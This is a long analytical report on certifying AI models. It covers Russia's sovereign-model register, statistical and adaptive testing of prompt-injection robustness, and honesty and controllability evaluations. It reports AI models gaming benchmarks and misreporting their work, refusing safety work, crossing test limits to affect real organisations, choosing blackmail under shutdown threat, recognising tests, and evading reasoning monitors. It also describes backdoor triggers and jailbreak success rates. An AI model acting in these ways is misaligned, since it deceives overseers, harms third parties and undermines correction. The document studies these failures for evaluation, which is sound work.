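So the security agencies are involved again, but in a decision about origin. The table compares the labels, and its rows for sovereign and national models include the draft rules, which could still change.

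| Label | Developer's origin | Location | Security | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted software | Russian | Development and updates in Russia | Test centre, 30-day fixes, certificate for products with security functions | Not covered |
| Trusted AI model (dropped) | No condition | Data processing in Russia | FSTEC and FSB requirements | Quality requirements for each sector |
| Sovereign AI model | Russian at every stage | Russian-owned data centres in Russia | Agreement of security bodies | Law and "traditional values" |
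| National AI model | Russian, with open-source foreign components allowed | Russian-owned data centres in Russia | Agreement of security bodies | Law and "traditional values" |

The statuses also bring benefits unrelated to test results, including state support and access to government data for training. From March 2027 the government can specify cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed, although some existing systems have until September 2032 to comply. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) stress in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* that the law doesn't otherwise ban foreign models.

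### The case for using origin as evidence of safety

The Russian government justifies the power to exclude other models partly on safety grounds. The law's explanatory note, as summarised in Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), cites the importance of safety in "sensitive" areas such as government information systems, but also gives technological independence as an aim. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko spoke of wanting to support Russian AI and encourage its use in critical fields, which is an industrial aim as much as a security one.

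There is a serious argument that an AI system's origin affects its safety. A foreign developer, or a government pressuring one, could train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears in its input and then do something harmful. Testers who don't know the phrase might never discover the harmful behaviour. A provider abroad can also read what officials type into its service, and its government may be able to demand a copy. Foreign suppliers can withdraw their products too. bne IntelliNews reports that Nvidia can work out which country its AI chips are running in and block those used in Russia. Finally, a government can inspect a company within its own jurisdiction, order it to fix a fault and punish it if it refuses.

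These are good reasons to ask where a model comes from and who runs it. But most of them are about who has power over the service, which is only part of what a buyer needs to know about the three properties.

#### Controllability

Origin is most informative about controllability, because an agency can't reliably control a system that a company abroad can change or switch off. But even for controllability, where the model runs and who holds the weights matter more. If a Russian agency downloads Qwen and runs it on its own machines, Alibaba can't change it or switch it off. If the agency instead uses a Russian company's hosted service, that company can change it overnight unless a contract or a rule such as the one for trusted software prevents it.

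Whether a model complies with an order to stop depends on how the developer trained it and on the software around it. If an assistant didn't stop when ordered to, a Russian owner and a data centre in Moscow would make it easier to find someone to blame, and perhaps to cut the power, but they wouldn't make the assistant comply.

#### Robustness

For robustness, the supply-chain argument is strongest when the concern is a deliberately planted weakness. The sovereign status could help, because a developer that can reproduce the whole training process can in principle show an examiner which data went into it, though the examiner still has to check that data. The national status offers much less protection, because a weakness hidden in Qwen's weights could survive further training in Russia. If several listed models started from the same weights, they could all have that weakness, and a buyer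 who chose two national models for safety might find it in both.

Most robustness failures don't require sabotage. An assistant obeys white text in a claimant's letter because it fails to separate the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read. A domestic developer can make that mistake as easily as a foreign one. The malicious prompts in the August plan would be better evidence than any ownership record, provided the laboratory also tried to hijack the model's actions. The plan, as Antipov describes it, focuses on making the model break its own restrictions, which mostly concern what it may say.

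#### Honesty

Origin may predict which political claims a model repeats, since developers answer to different governments and train on different material. It doesn't follow that a domestic model is more honest. The Russian values test includes abstract ideas such as "historical memory", and in August experts were still asking how to turn them into measurable criteria. The test, like China's registration of generative AI services, could also favour a model that gives the official account insincerely.

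Legal authority over a developer doesn't solve this either, because a government that can order the developer to correct false answers can also order it to give them. Neither power matters much when an official asks an assistant how many documents it has read, since no ministry is likely to have a view on the right answer. The buyer needs to test whether the assistant reports its own work truthfully.

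#### What the first entries could show

No Russian model had sovereign or national status when the ministry published its draft rules in November. The minister, Maksut Shadaev, expects at least two sovereign models and several national ones to be registered in spring 2027 (Tserkovny, 2026, *Шадаев*). Until then nobody can compare listed models with unlisted ones, so any claim that the register selects for safer models would be a guess.

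Once the register opens, a laboratory could make the comparison fairly easily by giving the same letters with hidden instructions to GigaChat, Alice AI and the version of Qwen that Alice AI started from, on the same machines with the same tools and filters. If Alice AI did no better than Qwen, a buyer could have learned nothing about its resistance to this attack from its national status. If it did much better, the laboratory would still have to find out whether the cause was something the register requires or good work by Yandex's engineers. In either case the buyer would learn more from the scores than from the status, which is a reason for a register to publish both, in separate columns.

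## Testing robustness

Before a laboratory can compare GigaChat with Qwen on letters that contain hidden instructions, it has to decide what counts as a failure, which letters to use, how hard the attacker may try and how certain the result has to be. Once an assessor has settled those points, "robust" becomes a claim that someone can test. For the assistant in the benefits office, the claim might be:

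- Behaviour: the assistant never approves a claim because a letter tells it to.
- Inputs: letters in English of up to ten pages, typed or scanned.
- Attacker: one experienced tester with 40 hours, 10,000 trial letters and a full description of the filters, but no access to the weights.
- Failure rate: below 0.15% on ordinary letters and below 5% for the best letter the attacker finds, both with 95% confidence.

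The behaviour has to be specific because an average over several behaviours can hide the dangerous one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. In January 2025, CAISI's staff reported in its *Technical Blog* that they had tried to make an AI agent carry out five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but some tasks succeeded much more often than others, and a buyer would care far more about the ransom than the email.

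The order of events can matter too. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that browse the web. Where a defence raises an alarm on detecting an attack, the paper counts the attack as successful only if the harmful action comes before the first alarm. The assessor also has to measure how well the system does its ordinary work, because an assistant that ignored every letter would never approve a claim by mistake but would fail at its job.

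### A model has no list to check

Common Criteria evaluators can test cipher suites thoroughly because the number of suites is limited. They offer the device one suite at a time, and one test is more or less enough to check each.

Patel points out that even the prescribed tests don't cover how requirements interact, such as what happens when a device resumes an earlier session after someone has revoked a certificate. A device with twelve cipher suites and ten on-off settings has 12,288 combinations, and evaluators test only a few of them.

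An AI model's behaviour is, in Patel's words, "a learned function, not a list". People can't specify its typical failures, such as mistakes on hostile or unfamiliar inputs, in advance and have to discover them. Patel concludes that it is unclear what a security requirement for such a component should state, or what a prescribed test of it would look like. This part of the paper reasons from the structure of the standard, not from laboratory experience, but the number of possible inputs supports its conclusion. Twenty words chosen from a vocabulary of 1,000 can form 10^60 sequences, and a claimant's letter is much longer. Testing one letter also doesn't show how the model will handle similar ones, because a small change in wording can change its behaviour a lot.

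Engineers who build self-driving vehicles and drones have the same problem. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's test accuracy, the variety of the test inputs and the share of its network they activate provide little evidence that the whole machine is safe. Mathematical proof doesn't work well either, because the models are too large and nobody can write a complete specification of what they should do. The paper proposes writing requirements for the parts around the model instead. For example, a monitor could watch the model's decisions and hand control to a simpler, proven program when those decisions become unsafe.

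In the benefits office, this could mean giving the assistant an account that has no permission to approve claims. An evaluator could check this the way Common Criteria does, because an account's permissions form a finite list. It is probably the most reliable protection available to an agency. But a hidden instruction could still make the assistant write a misleading summary, which might lead a caseworker to approve the claim. Zheng and colleagues are also setting out a research agenda, so they have no results showing how well the approach works with large models.

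### What a clean test run proves

For the behaviour of the model itself, an assessor has to test a sample. Suppose the assistant fails on a fraction p of all letters. The chance that it gets through n independent test letters without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no failures.

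If the assistant handles 2,000 letters without a failure, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.15%. That bound still allows up to about 1,500 failures in a million letters, a volume that a national benefits system could easily receive. A single failure in the 2,000 would raise the bound to about 0.24%. To show with the same confidence that the assistant fails less than once in a million letters, the laboratory would need about three million trials without a failure.

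The same kind of calculation shows when two laboratories' results really differ. If an assistant followed hidden instructions in 100 of 5,000 test letters, its true rate on that kind of letter is probably between 1.6% and 2.4%. If a second laboratory got 9% on the same kind of letter, the gap would reflect a real difference in the system or the test, because chance would almost never produce one that large.

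These bounds depend on conditions that are easy to break. The trials have to be independent. If a laboratory makes 2,000 letters from 40 templates by changing names and dates, and the assistant reacts only to the template, the laboratory has run only 40 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 7.5%. The test letters also have to resemble the letters the office receives, and the assistant must not recognise the test and behave differently because of it. NIST's guidance AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyse their results.

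Repeating an attack can also make it more likely to succeed, because a model can respond differently to the same input each time. When CAISI tried each of its five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. An assistant that ignores the instructions in a claimant's letter once may follow them when the claimant sends the letter again.

### Why the bound fails against an attacker

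The 3/n bound applies to letters drawn at random from some pool, but an attacker chooses which letters to send. If the true failure rate were 0.15%, even someone who sent 2,000 different letters picked at random from the same pool would have a 95% chance that at least one worked, by the same arithmetic. The attacker could then reuse that letter, which might work almost every time. An office would probably notice 2,000 strange letters from one person, but if the same model is on public sale, the attacker can practise elsewhere and send the office only the letter that worked.

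A serious attacker also learns from each attempt, using the system's response to revise the attack before trying again. Researchers call an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it for the particular defence and revises it in this way. A fixed test instead reuses attacks written earlier, often for other models.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Some were against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden help from a model, and others were against prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads. For each defence, the researchers chose among human attackers and three kinds of automated search, depending on which they thought most likely to work. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most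 of the defences, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers checked by hand that the successes were real.

Two of the defences add to or rearrange the model's instructions. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. Against a model that its developers had specially trained to resist prompt injection, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. The team also attacked four filters that screen for malicious text. Three let through more than 90% of the attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

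The researchers organised an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search for attacks succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A laboratory that used only automated attacks could therefore pass a system that a person could break.

Other studies had similar results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues had earlier bypassed all eight prompt-injection defences they tested, with success rates above 50%. In work dated January 2025, a team from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The team developed new attacks on some tasks and tried them on others. The success rate rose from 11% with the best existing attack to 81% with the best new one. The new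 attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces for which the team hadn't designed them.

*PromptArmor* (2025) describes a counterexample, a defence that kept attack success low when its developers attacked it with an automated tool. The tool wrote new attacks using feedback on which earlier ones had worked, and the developers then tested the five most successful. This is better evidence than a fixed test, but it covers only one method of attack, and the developers were testing their own defence. Nasr and colleagues would call a defence robust only if every adaptive attack failed, including attacks by people.

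The results of Nasr and colleagues have limits too. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how difficult it was. An agency therefore can't tell from their figures whether an attacker would need an hour or a month. The attacker's knowledge also affected the result. Against a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions, automated search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. A robustness claim therefore has to include what the attacker knew and how long they had.

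### Measuring how much effort a safeguard withstands

A pass-or-fail test is not very useful if a determined attacker can break nearly every system. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people tried to hijack 13 leading models. They made more than 250,000 attempts, about 19,000 per model on average. They hijacked every model at least once, so a list that accepted only models nobody had hijacked would have excluded all 13.

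The models still differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and the more capable ones weren't always more resistant. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were also likely to work on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round. An assessor could therefore start testing each new applicant's system with attacks that had worked on resistant models. If these attacks succeeded, the system would clearly be weak, but if they failed, it would need further testing because an attacker could still design a new attack for it.

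CAISI did something like this in July 2026 with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI started with 31 publicly available attacks. It used one set of examples to pick the most effective attack for each situation and another to measure that attack, across four malicious tasks and three routes into the system (emails, calendar events and documents). None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

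CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. It recorded the success rate of the best attack found so far after each new candidate, and repeated the search five times to see how much the result depended on chance. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more candidates than the other downloadable models, but fewer than the closed US models. It had a perfect score on the public attacks, so only the second test showed how it compared with the others.

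This comes closest to what a list needs, because it measures resistance by how much effort an attack takes. But the effort test covered only one malicious task and one route, and it measured effort in candidate attacks, which are hard to convert into hours of human work. CAISI also tested the US models with the safeguards their developers add to the public versions, but tested the Chinese models without added safeguards, as an agency would run them if it downloaded the weights and added nothing. That is a fair test of what such an agency would get, but it doesn't show whether the weights themselves are weaker.

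### DeepSeek, a registered service

China's registration of generative AI is a case where a government listing can be compared with outside tests. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) lists the Chinese developer DeepSeek among the services that had completed filing by the end of March 2025. In *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, Trivium China counted three DeepSeek records across two registers in April.

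It is harder to tell which DeepSeek models those records cover. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 records and found that they list model families, not versions. V3 and R1 share a single "DeepSeek" entry, and developers have rarely filed again after an update.

In September 2025, CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. The last two came out after the filing that China Daily reported. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, it still complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models in the test. Agents based on it were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents based on leading US models to follow malicious instructions they came across during a task. In simulations,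 hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

CAISI had an interest in the outcome of its tests. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Other researchers can download the same weights and run their own jailbreak tests, although some of CAISI's benchmarks are private.

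CAISI also didn't test the service that DeepSeek had registered. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights locally, so its tests left out any filters that DeepSeek adds to the service. The results are most relevant to an organisation outside China that downloads the model.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a later study for the research organisation FAR.AI, did test V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own official interface for developers. The model refused every plain request for help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks, terrorism or chemical weapons. The researchers then tried three ways around its safeguards, and each worked 98% to 100% of the time in every area they tested. The slowest took an attacker about 150 minutes, and the quickest took about 15 because someone had already published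 it for an earlier DeepSeek model and it worked on V4 Pro unchanged.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, but its published results covered capability and cost, not resistance to attack. Qian's data ends in November 2025, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek filed V4 Pro separately.

These results don't contradict DeepSeek's registration, since China's test sets no pass rate for resisting attacks. But they show that an assessor learns little from plain requests alone. V4 Pro would have scored perfectly on a test of only such requests, but 15 minutes of work was enough to defeat its safeguards.

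### What to put in the listing

No assessor can certify that an attacker will never succeed. As Nasr and colleagues put it, the most a test can do is fail to prove that a defence is broken. But an assessor can report what somebody tried, for how long, on what date and with what result. With invented numbers, a listing for the benefits assistant might contain this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Named version, system prompt, filters and tools |
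| Date of test | 12 October 2026 |
| Attackers | Three experienced testers, 40 hours each, with a full description of the filters |
| Result of attack | One tester got a false claim approved after 31 hours; the other two did not |
| Reliability of the best attack | Worked in 18 of 60 repeats |
| Ordinary letters | No wrongful approvals in 2,000; 1,940 handled correctly |

Unlike a Common Criteria certificate, this entry would show how hard the evaluators tried to break the system. It would also report the results for attacks and ordinary letters separately, so nobody could take 2,000 clean letters as evidence of resistance to a determined fraudster.

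If all three testers had failed, the laboratory could report 120 hours without a successful attack. But that result would cover only those three people, and a more skilled tester might succeed in an afternoon. To make results from different laboratories easier to compare, each team could also attack the same reference model and report how long that took. A team that needed 30 hours to break a model that others had broken in two hours probably lacked effort or skill.

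The date is essential because the effort needed to break a system can fall suddenly. Once someone publishes a working attack, the next attacker only has to copy it, as happened with V4 Pro. An entry of 31 hours recorded in October could be badly out of date by November.

The US government has already taken a step towards this kind of testing before it buys. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support the GSA's evaluation of AI at the procurement stage for USAi, a government AI service. If the results included the hours of effort an attack took, an agency could weigh them against what an attacker stands to gain. At $100 an hour, 31 hours of work costs $3,100, which is too much to spend on one small fraudulent claim. If the same letter works on hundreds of claims, the cost per claim is low, and the agency would be wise to stop letting the assistant approve them.

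## Testing honesty and controllability

When a tester breaks the benefits assistant's defences, the failure is easy to see because the assistant approves a false claim. Dishonesty is harder to spot because a wrong answer may be a lie or a mistake. Controllability is hard to test because an assistant that stops when a tester orders it to may not stop in a real office. Assessors have workable tests for parts of both properties, but a model can pass them because it recognises the test or because its developer trained it on similar cases.

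### Separating lies from mistakes

Suppose a claimant asks the assistant for the monthly income limit, which is $2,000. The answer is accurate if it gives that figure, but it is honest if it gives the figure the assistant takes to be the limit.

| What the assistant believes | What it tells the claimant | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| $1,900 | $1,900 | No | Yes |
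| $2,000 | $1,900 | No | No |
| $1,900 | $2,000 | Yes | No |

An accuracy test marks $2,000 as right and $1,900 as wrong regardless of what the assistant believed, so it penalises honest mistakes and rewards lies that happen to be true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many benchmarks presented as measures of honesty are accuracy tests.

Their own benchmark, MASK, compares two answers from the same model. The tester first asks a question neutrally and treats the answer as the model's belief. The tester then asks in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie, and checks whether the new answer contradicts that belief. MASK has more than 1,500 examples of six types, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). The last column below gives an invented example of each type, set in a benefits office.

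| Type | What the test does | Benefits-office example |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts | Puts the model in a situation that encourages it to misreport a widely documented fact | Its instructions are to reduce appeals, and a claimant asks whether the law allows one |
| Situation-provided facts | Gives the model facts privately and encourages it to tell the user something else | It knows payments will be late, has instructions to reassure people, and a claimant asks when the money will come |
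| Doubling down | Checks whether the model repeats a falsehood it has already stated | It has told a claimant that no appeal exists, and the claimant asks if it is sure |
| Fabricated statistics | Checks whether the model invents or manipulates figures | A manager wants a number showing that fraud has doubled |
| Continuations | Asks the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods | A half-written leaflet misstates the savings rules |
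| Disinformation generation | Asks the model to produce and spread misinformation | Someone requests posts claiming that a benefit has closed |

In the first example, the assistant might say under neutral questioning that claimants can appeal. If it then tells a claimant the decision is final, it has lied. If it says it can't discuss appeals, the assessor needs a rule for refusals. Counting refusals as honest would give a perfect score to an assistant that refused every question, so a listing should report them separately. In the second example, the assessor doesn't need to ask about beliefs, because the model's instructions contain the facts.

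This method can't detect a model that gives the same false answer with and without pressure. For example, a model trained to repeat an official account of some event would repeat it both times and pass. The test also needs a stable belief to compare with, so an assessor would have to ask the neutral question several times and exclude items on which the answers varied.

Some of the items also test obedience. When an operator instructs an assistant to mislead claimants, the assistant can pass the honesty test only by disobeying. A government that wants both honesty and controllability therefore has to specify which instructions an assistant should refuse.

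Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Most of the leading models did well on existing truthfulness benchmarks but still lied substantially under pressure. These results date from March 2025, several generations of models ago, so an agency can't apply them to an assistant it would buy now. An assessor would have to run the test again on the version being considered for listing.

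Narrower honesty tests are easier to base a listing on. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. It covers five languages, in text and speech. An agency could reasonably want that result for an assistant that answers its phones, but the result would not show whether the assistant tells callers the truth about their claims.

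### Checking an assistant's report against its log

A tester can check the assistant's claims about its own work against a log instead of asking about its beliefs. If the assistant says it checked all forty documents and the log shows it checked fewer, the report is false. The assistant could have lost track of what it did rather than lied, but the caseworker needs to know about that fault too.

AISI studied cheating, which it defines as completing a task through unintended or unauthorised means, and every model it tested for this behaviour tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably report it when asked. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases and often presented actions that met AISI's definition of cheating as permitted.

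Newer models may cheat less without reporting their work more truthfully. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes running an unfinished benchmark on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model. The cheating first looked like a grading error because Fable's descriptions of its solutions were so convincing, but they gave slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it gives assessors a good reason to compare every report with the log.

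### Testing limits, correction and shutdown

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, tested whether models obey an explicit limit. It gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The first set didn't mention cheating, the second told the model to solve the task legitimately, and the third listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no rule to 8.5% under the strictest instructions. Even then, eight models passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions increased cheating in four.

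Current models differ widely on tests of this kind. In December 2026 Gray Swan began publishing scores for how often agents take shortcuts or cross boundaries they shouldn't. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one example, an agent whose task was to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. A gap this large is useful to a buyer, but the low score is weaker evidence than it looks. By the 3/n bound, an agent with no failures in 25 independent scenarios could still fail in about one in eight others.

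On correction, AISI has tested whether models undermine research meant to make AI safer. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used four leading models as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage. Two Claude models frequently refused to do safety-related work. Open refusal is inconvenient for an administrator but much easier to deal with than hidden sabotage. In a later round, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 didn't appear to share the problem.

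Anthropic tests models for what it calls agentic misalignment, including in response to a threat of shutdown. In one fictional scenario, a model with the goal of serving American interests reads company emails revealing that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, object openly or blackmail him. Two other scenarios offer a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of runs on average across the three scenarios, while Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, never did.

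### Intent or confusing instructions

Researchers disagree about what such failures mean. Some of the models that chose blackmail wrote that being switched off would stop them from pursuing their goal, which looks like intent. But the test had given them that goal, and a strongly worded goal can seem like an instruction to put it first.

Kutasov and colleagues instead think that the model treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do, because the setting was unfamiliar. Most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools on its own. In one scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which supports this view. If they are right, the failure came from a gap in training rather than a lasting wish to survive.

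Real incidents are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them on the open internet. A model that believed its instructions would have thought nobody could get hurt. That defence is weaker for a test of Claude Mythos 5 in which AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organisations.

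A tester can check whether unclear instructions caused the cheating by clarifying them and running the test again. In Kouremetis's study, about three quarters of the cheating disappeared under the strictest rules, so much of it could have come from unclear limits. But strict rules are also a hint that someone is checking. In peralice's test, adding one line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, although the line didn't prohibit anything. To tell whether clearer rules or signs of a test reduced the cheating, an assessor would have to vary the two independently.

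The answer matters to an agency because clearer instructions can fix confusion, and the listing could include them. If a model has a goal of its own, better wording might only move the problem to a situation nobody tested. But an assessor can report how often the assistant crossed a stated limit without first settling the dispute.

### Whether a score measures what its name suggests

Kouremetis's results also show how a benchmark meant to measure hacking skill can measure the wrong thing. With no rule against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of all passes were false. All but one of the 22 models cheated, and some had scores up to five times too high. Earlier audits of Cybench, a similar benchmark, had found much less cheating, with NIST finding it in 0.3% of its logs. A list that relied on the headline scores would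 have counted the ability to find shortcuts as hacking skill.

A safety test can also fail to predict behaviour in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or restriction. All six behaved worse in the tests. An approved list based on those tests could therefore reject a system that would have behaved acceptably in an office.

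The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged the test's purpose. In an experiment, telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it a correct or incorrect purpose for the test changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. These tests therefore partly measure whether the model has guessed what the tester wants.

### Models that recognise a test

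Test awareness is a problem for robustness tests too, but it is a bigger problem for tests of honesty and controllability, because those properties are partly about how a system behaves when nobody is checking. With the hypothetical check described earlier, which passed 90% of good systems and 10% of bad ones, a listed system had a 90% chance of being good. If half of the bad systems recognise the test and behave well during it, the check passes 55% of bad systems, and the chance that a listed system is good falls to 62%.

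Researchers can look for signs of test awareness in what a model writes. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models.

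A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, so another method is to examine its internal activity. Anthropic does this with interpretability tools, which try to work out what the model is representing. A second AI model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears connected to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a buyer can't tell whether to raise or lower the other scores.

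Changing a single cue, as peralice did, measures that cue's effect directly. The same added line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. A laboratory that concluded from testing 5.1 that this cue didn't matter would have been wrong about the next release.

The developer and the assessor can disagree about such results even with the same evidence. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model in their tests, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. A certificate for one of the newer models would mean something different under each explanation.

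### Training to the test

A developer can also raise a score by training the model on cases that resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with Sonnet 4 and compared it with broader ethical training. The table gives the average rate of harmful choices in the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios. The amounts are in tokens, the pieces of words that models process.

| Added training | Amount | Harmful choices |
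|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Cases like the test, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar cases, with the model explaining its ethical reasons | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of those | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two kinds of training look equally good on this test. But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, where the small set of advice cases produced the best overall result. In the advice cases, a person faces the dilemma and the model only helps them think it through, so the model can't have learned how to act in the test scenarios by copying. Training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also carried over to situations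 the documents and stories didn't describe.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 using cases similar to the blackmail test, and the model then almost never resorted to blackmail. In situations very different from those cases, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. If an approved list had relied on the blackmail test alone, the two models would have received almost the same score.

The study covers only Anthropic's models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, and its audits test a limited set of failures. Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of 0% doesn't guarantee safety in every situation. An experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an assessor can't solve this problem just by inspecting the last stage of safety training. Two models trained identically at that stage ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained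 on different documents about how they should behave.

A published test for a government list loses value once vendors train on it. A provider that writes its own question bank, as in China's registration, could train on the questions it will face. Assessors could at least ask vendors to declare any training on similar cases, as Anthropic did, and then test the model on very different situations.

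### Less visible reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers read it for signs of deception or harmful plans. In the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues describe this as effective but warn that new training methods or larger models could make it less so. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight of AI might weaken. By December 2026, tests by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* showed that many of the properties oversight depends on were getting weaker, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

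One of those properties is that models need to write down their work to solve hard problems. AISI gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out any steps. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had solved problems that would take the same student about 6 minutes. If a model can reason that much without writing, a clean written record is weaker evidence that it considered nothing else.

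AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at controlling what their reasoning revealed, and at getting past a monitor that saw only their actions, when explicitly told to do so. It has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. Models still struggled to keep this up when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI therefore considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

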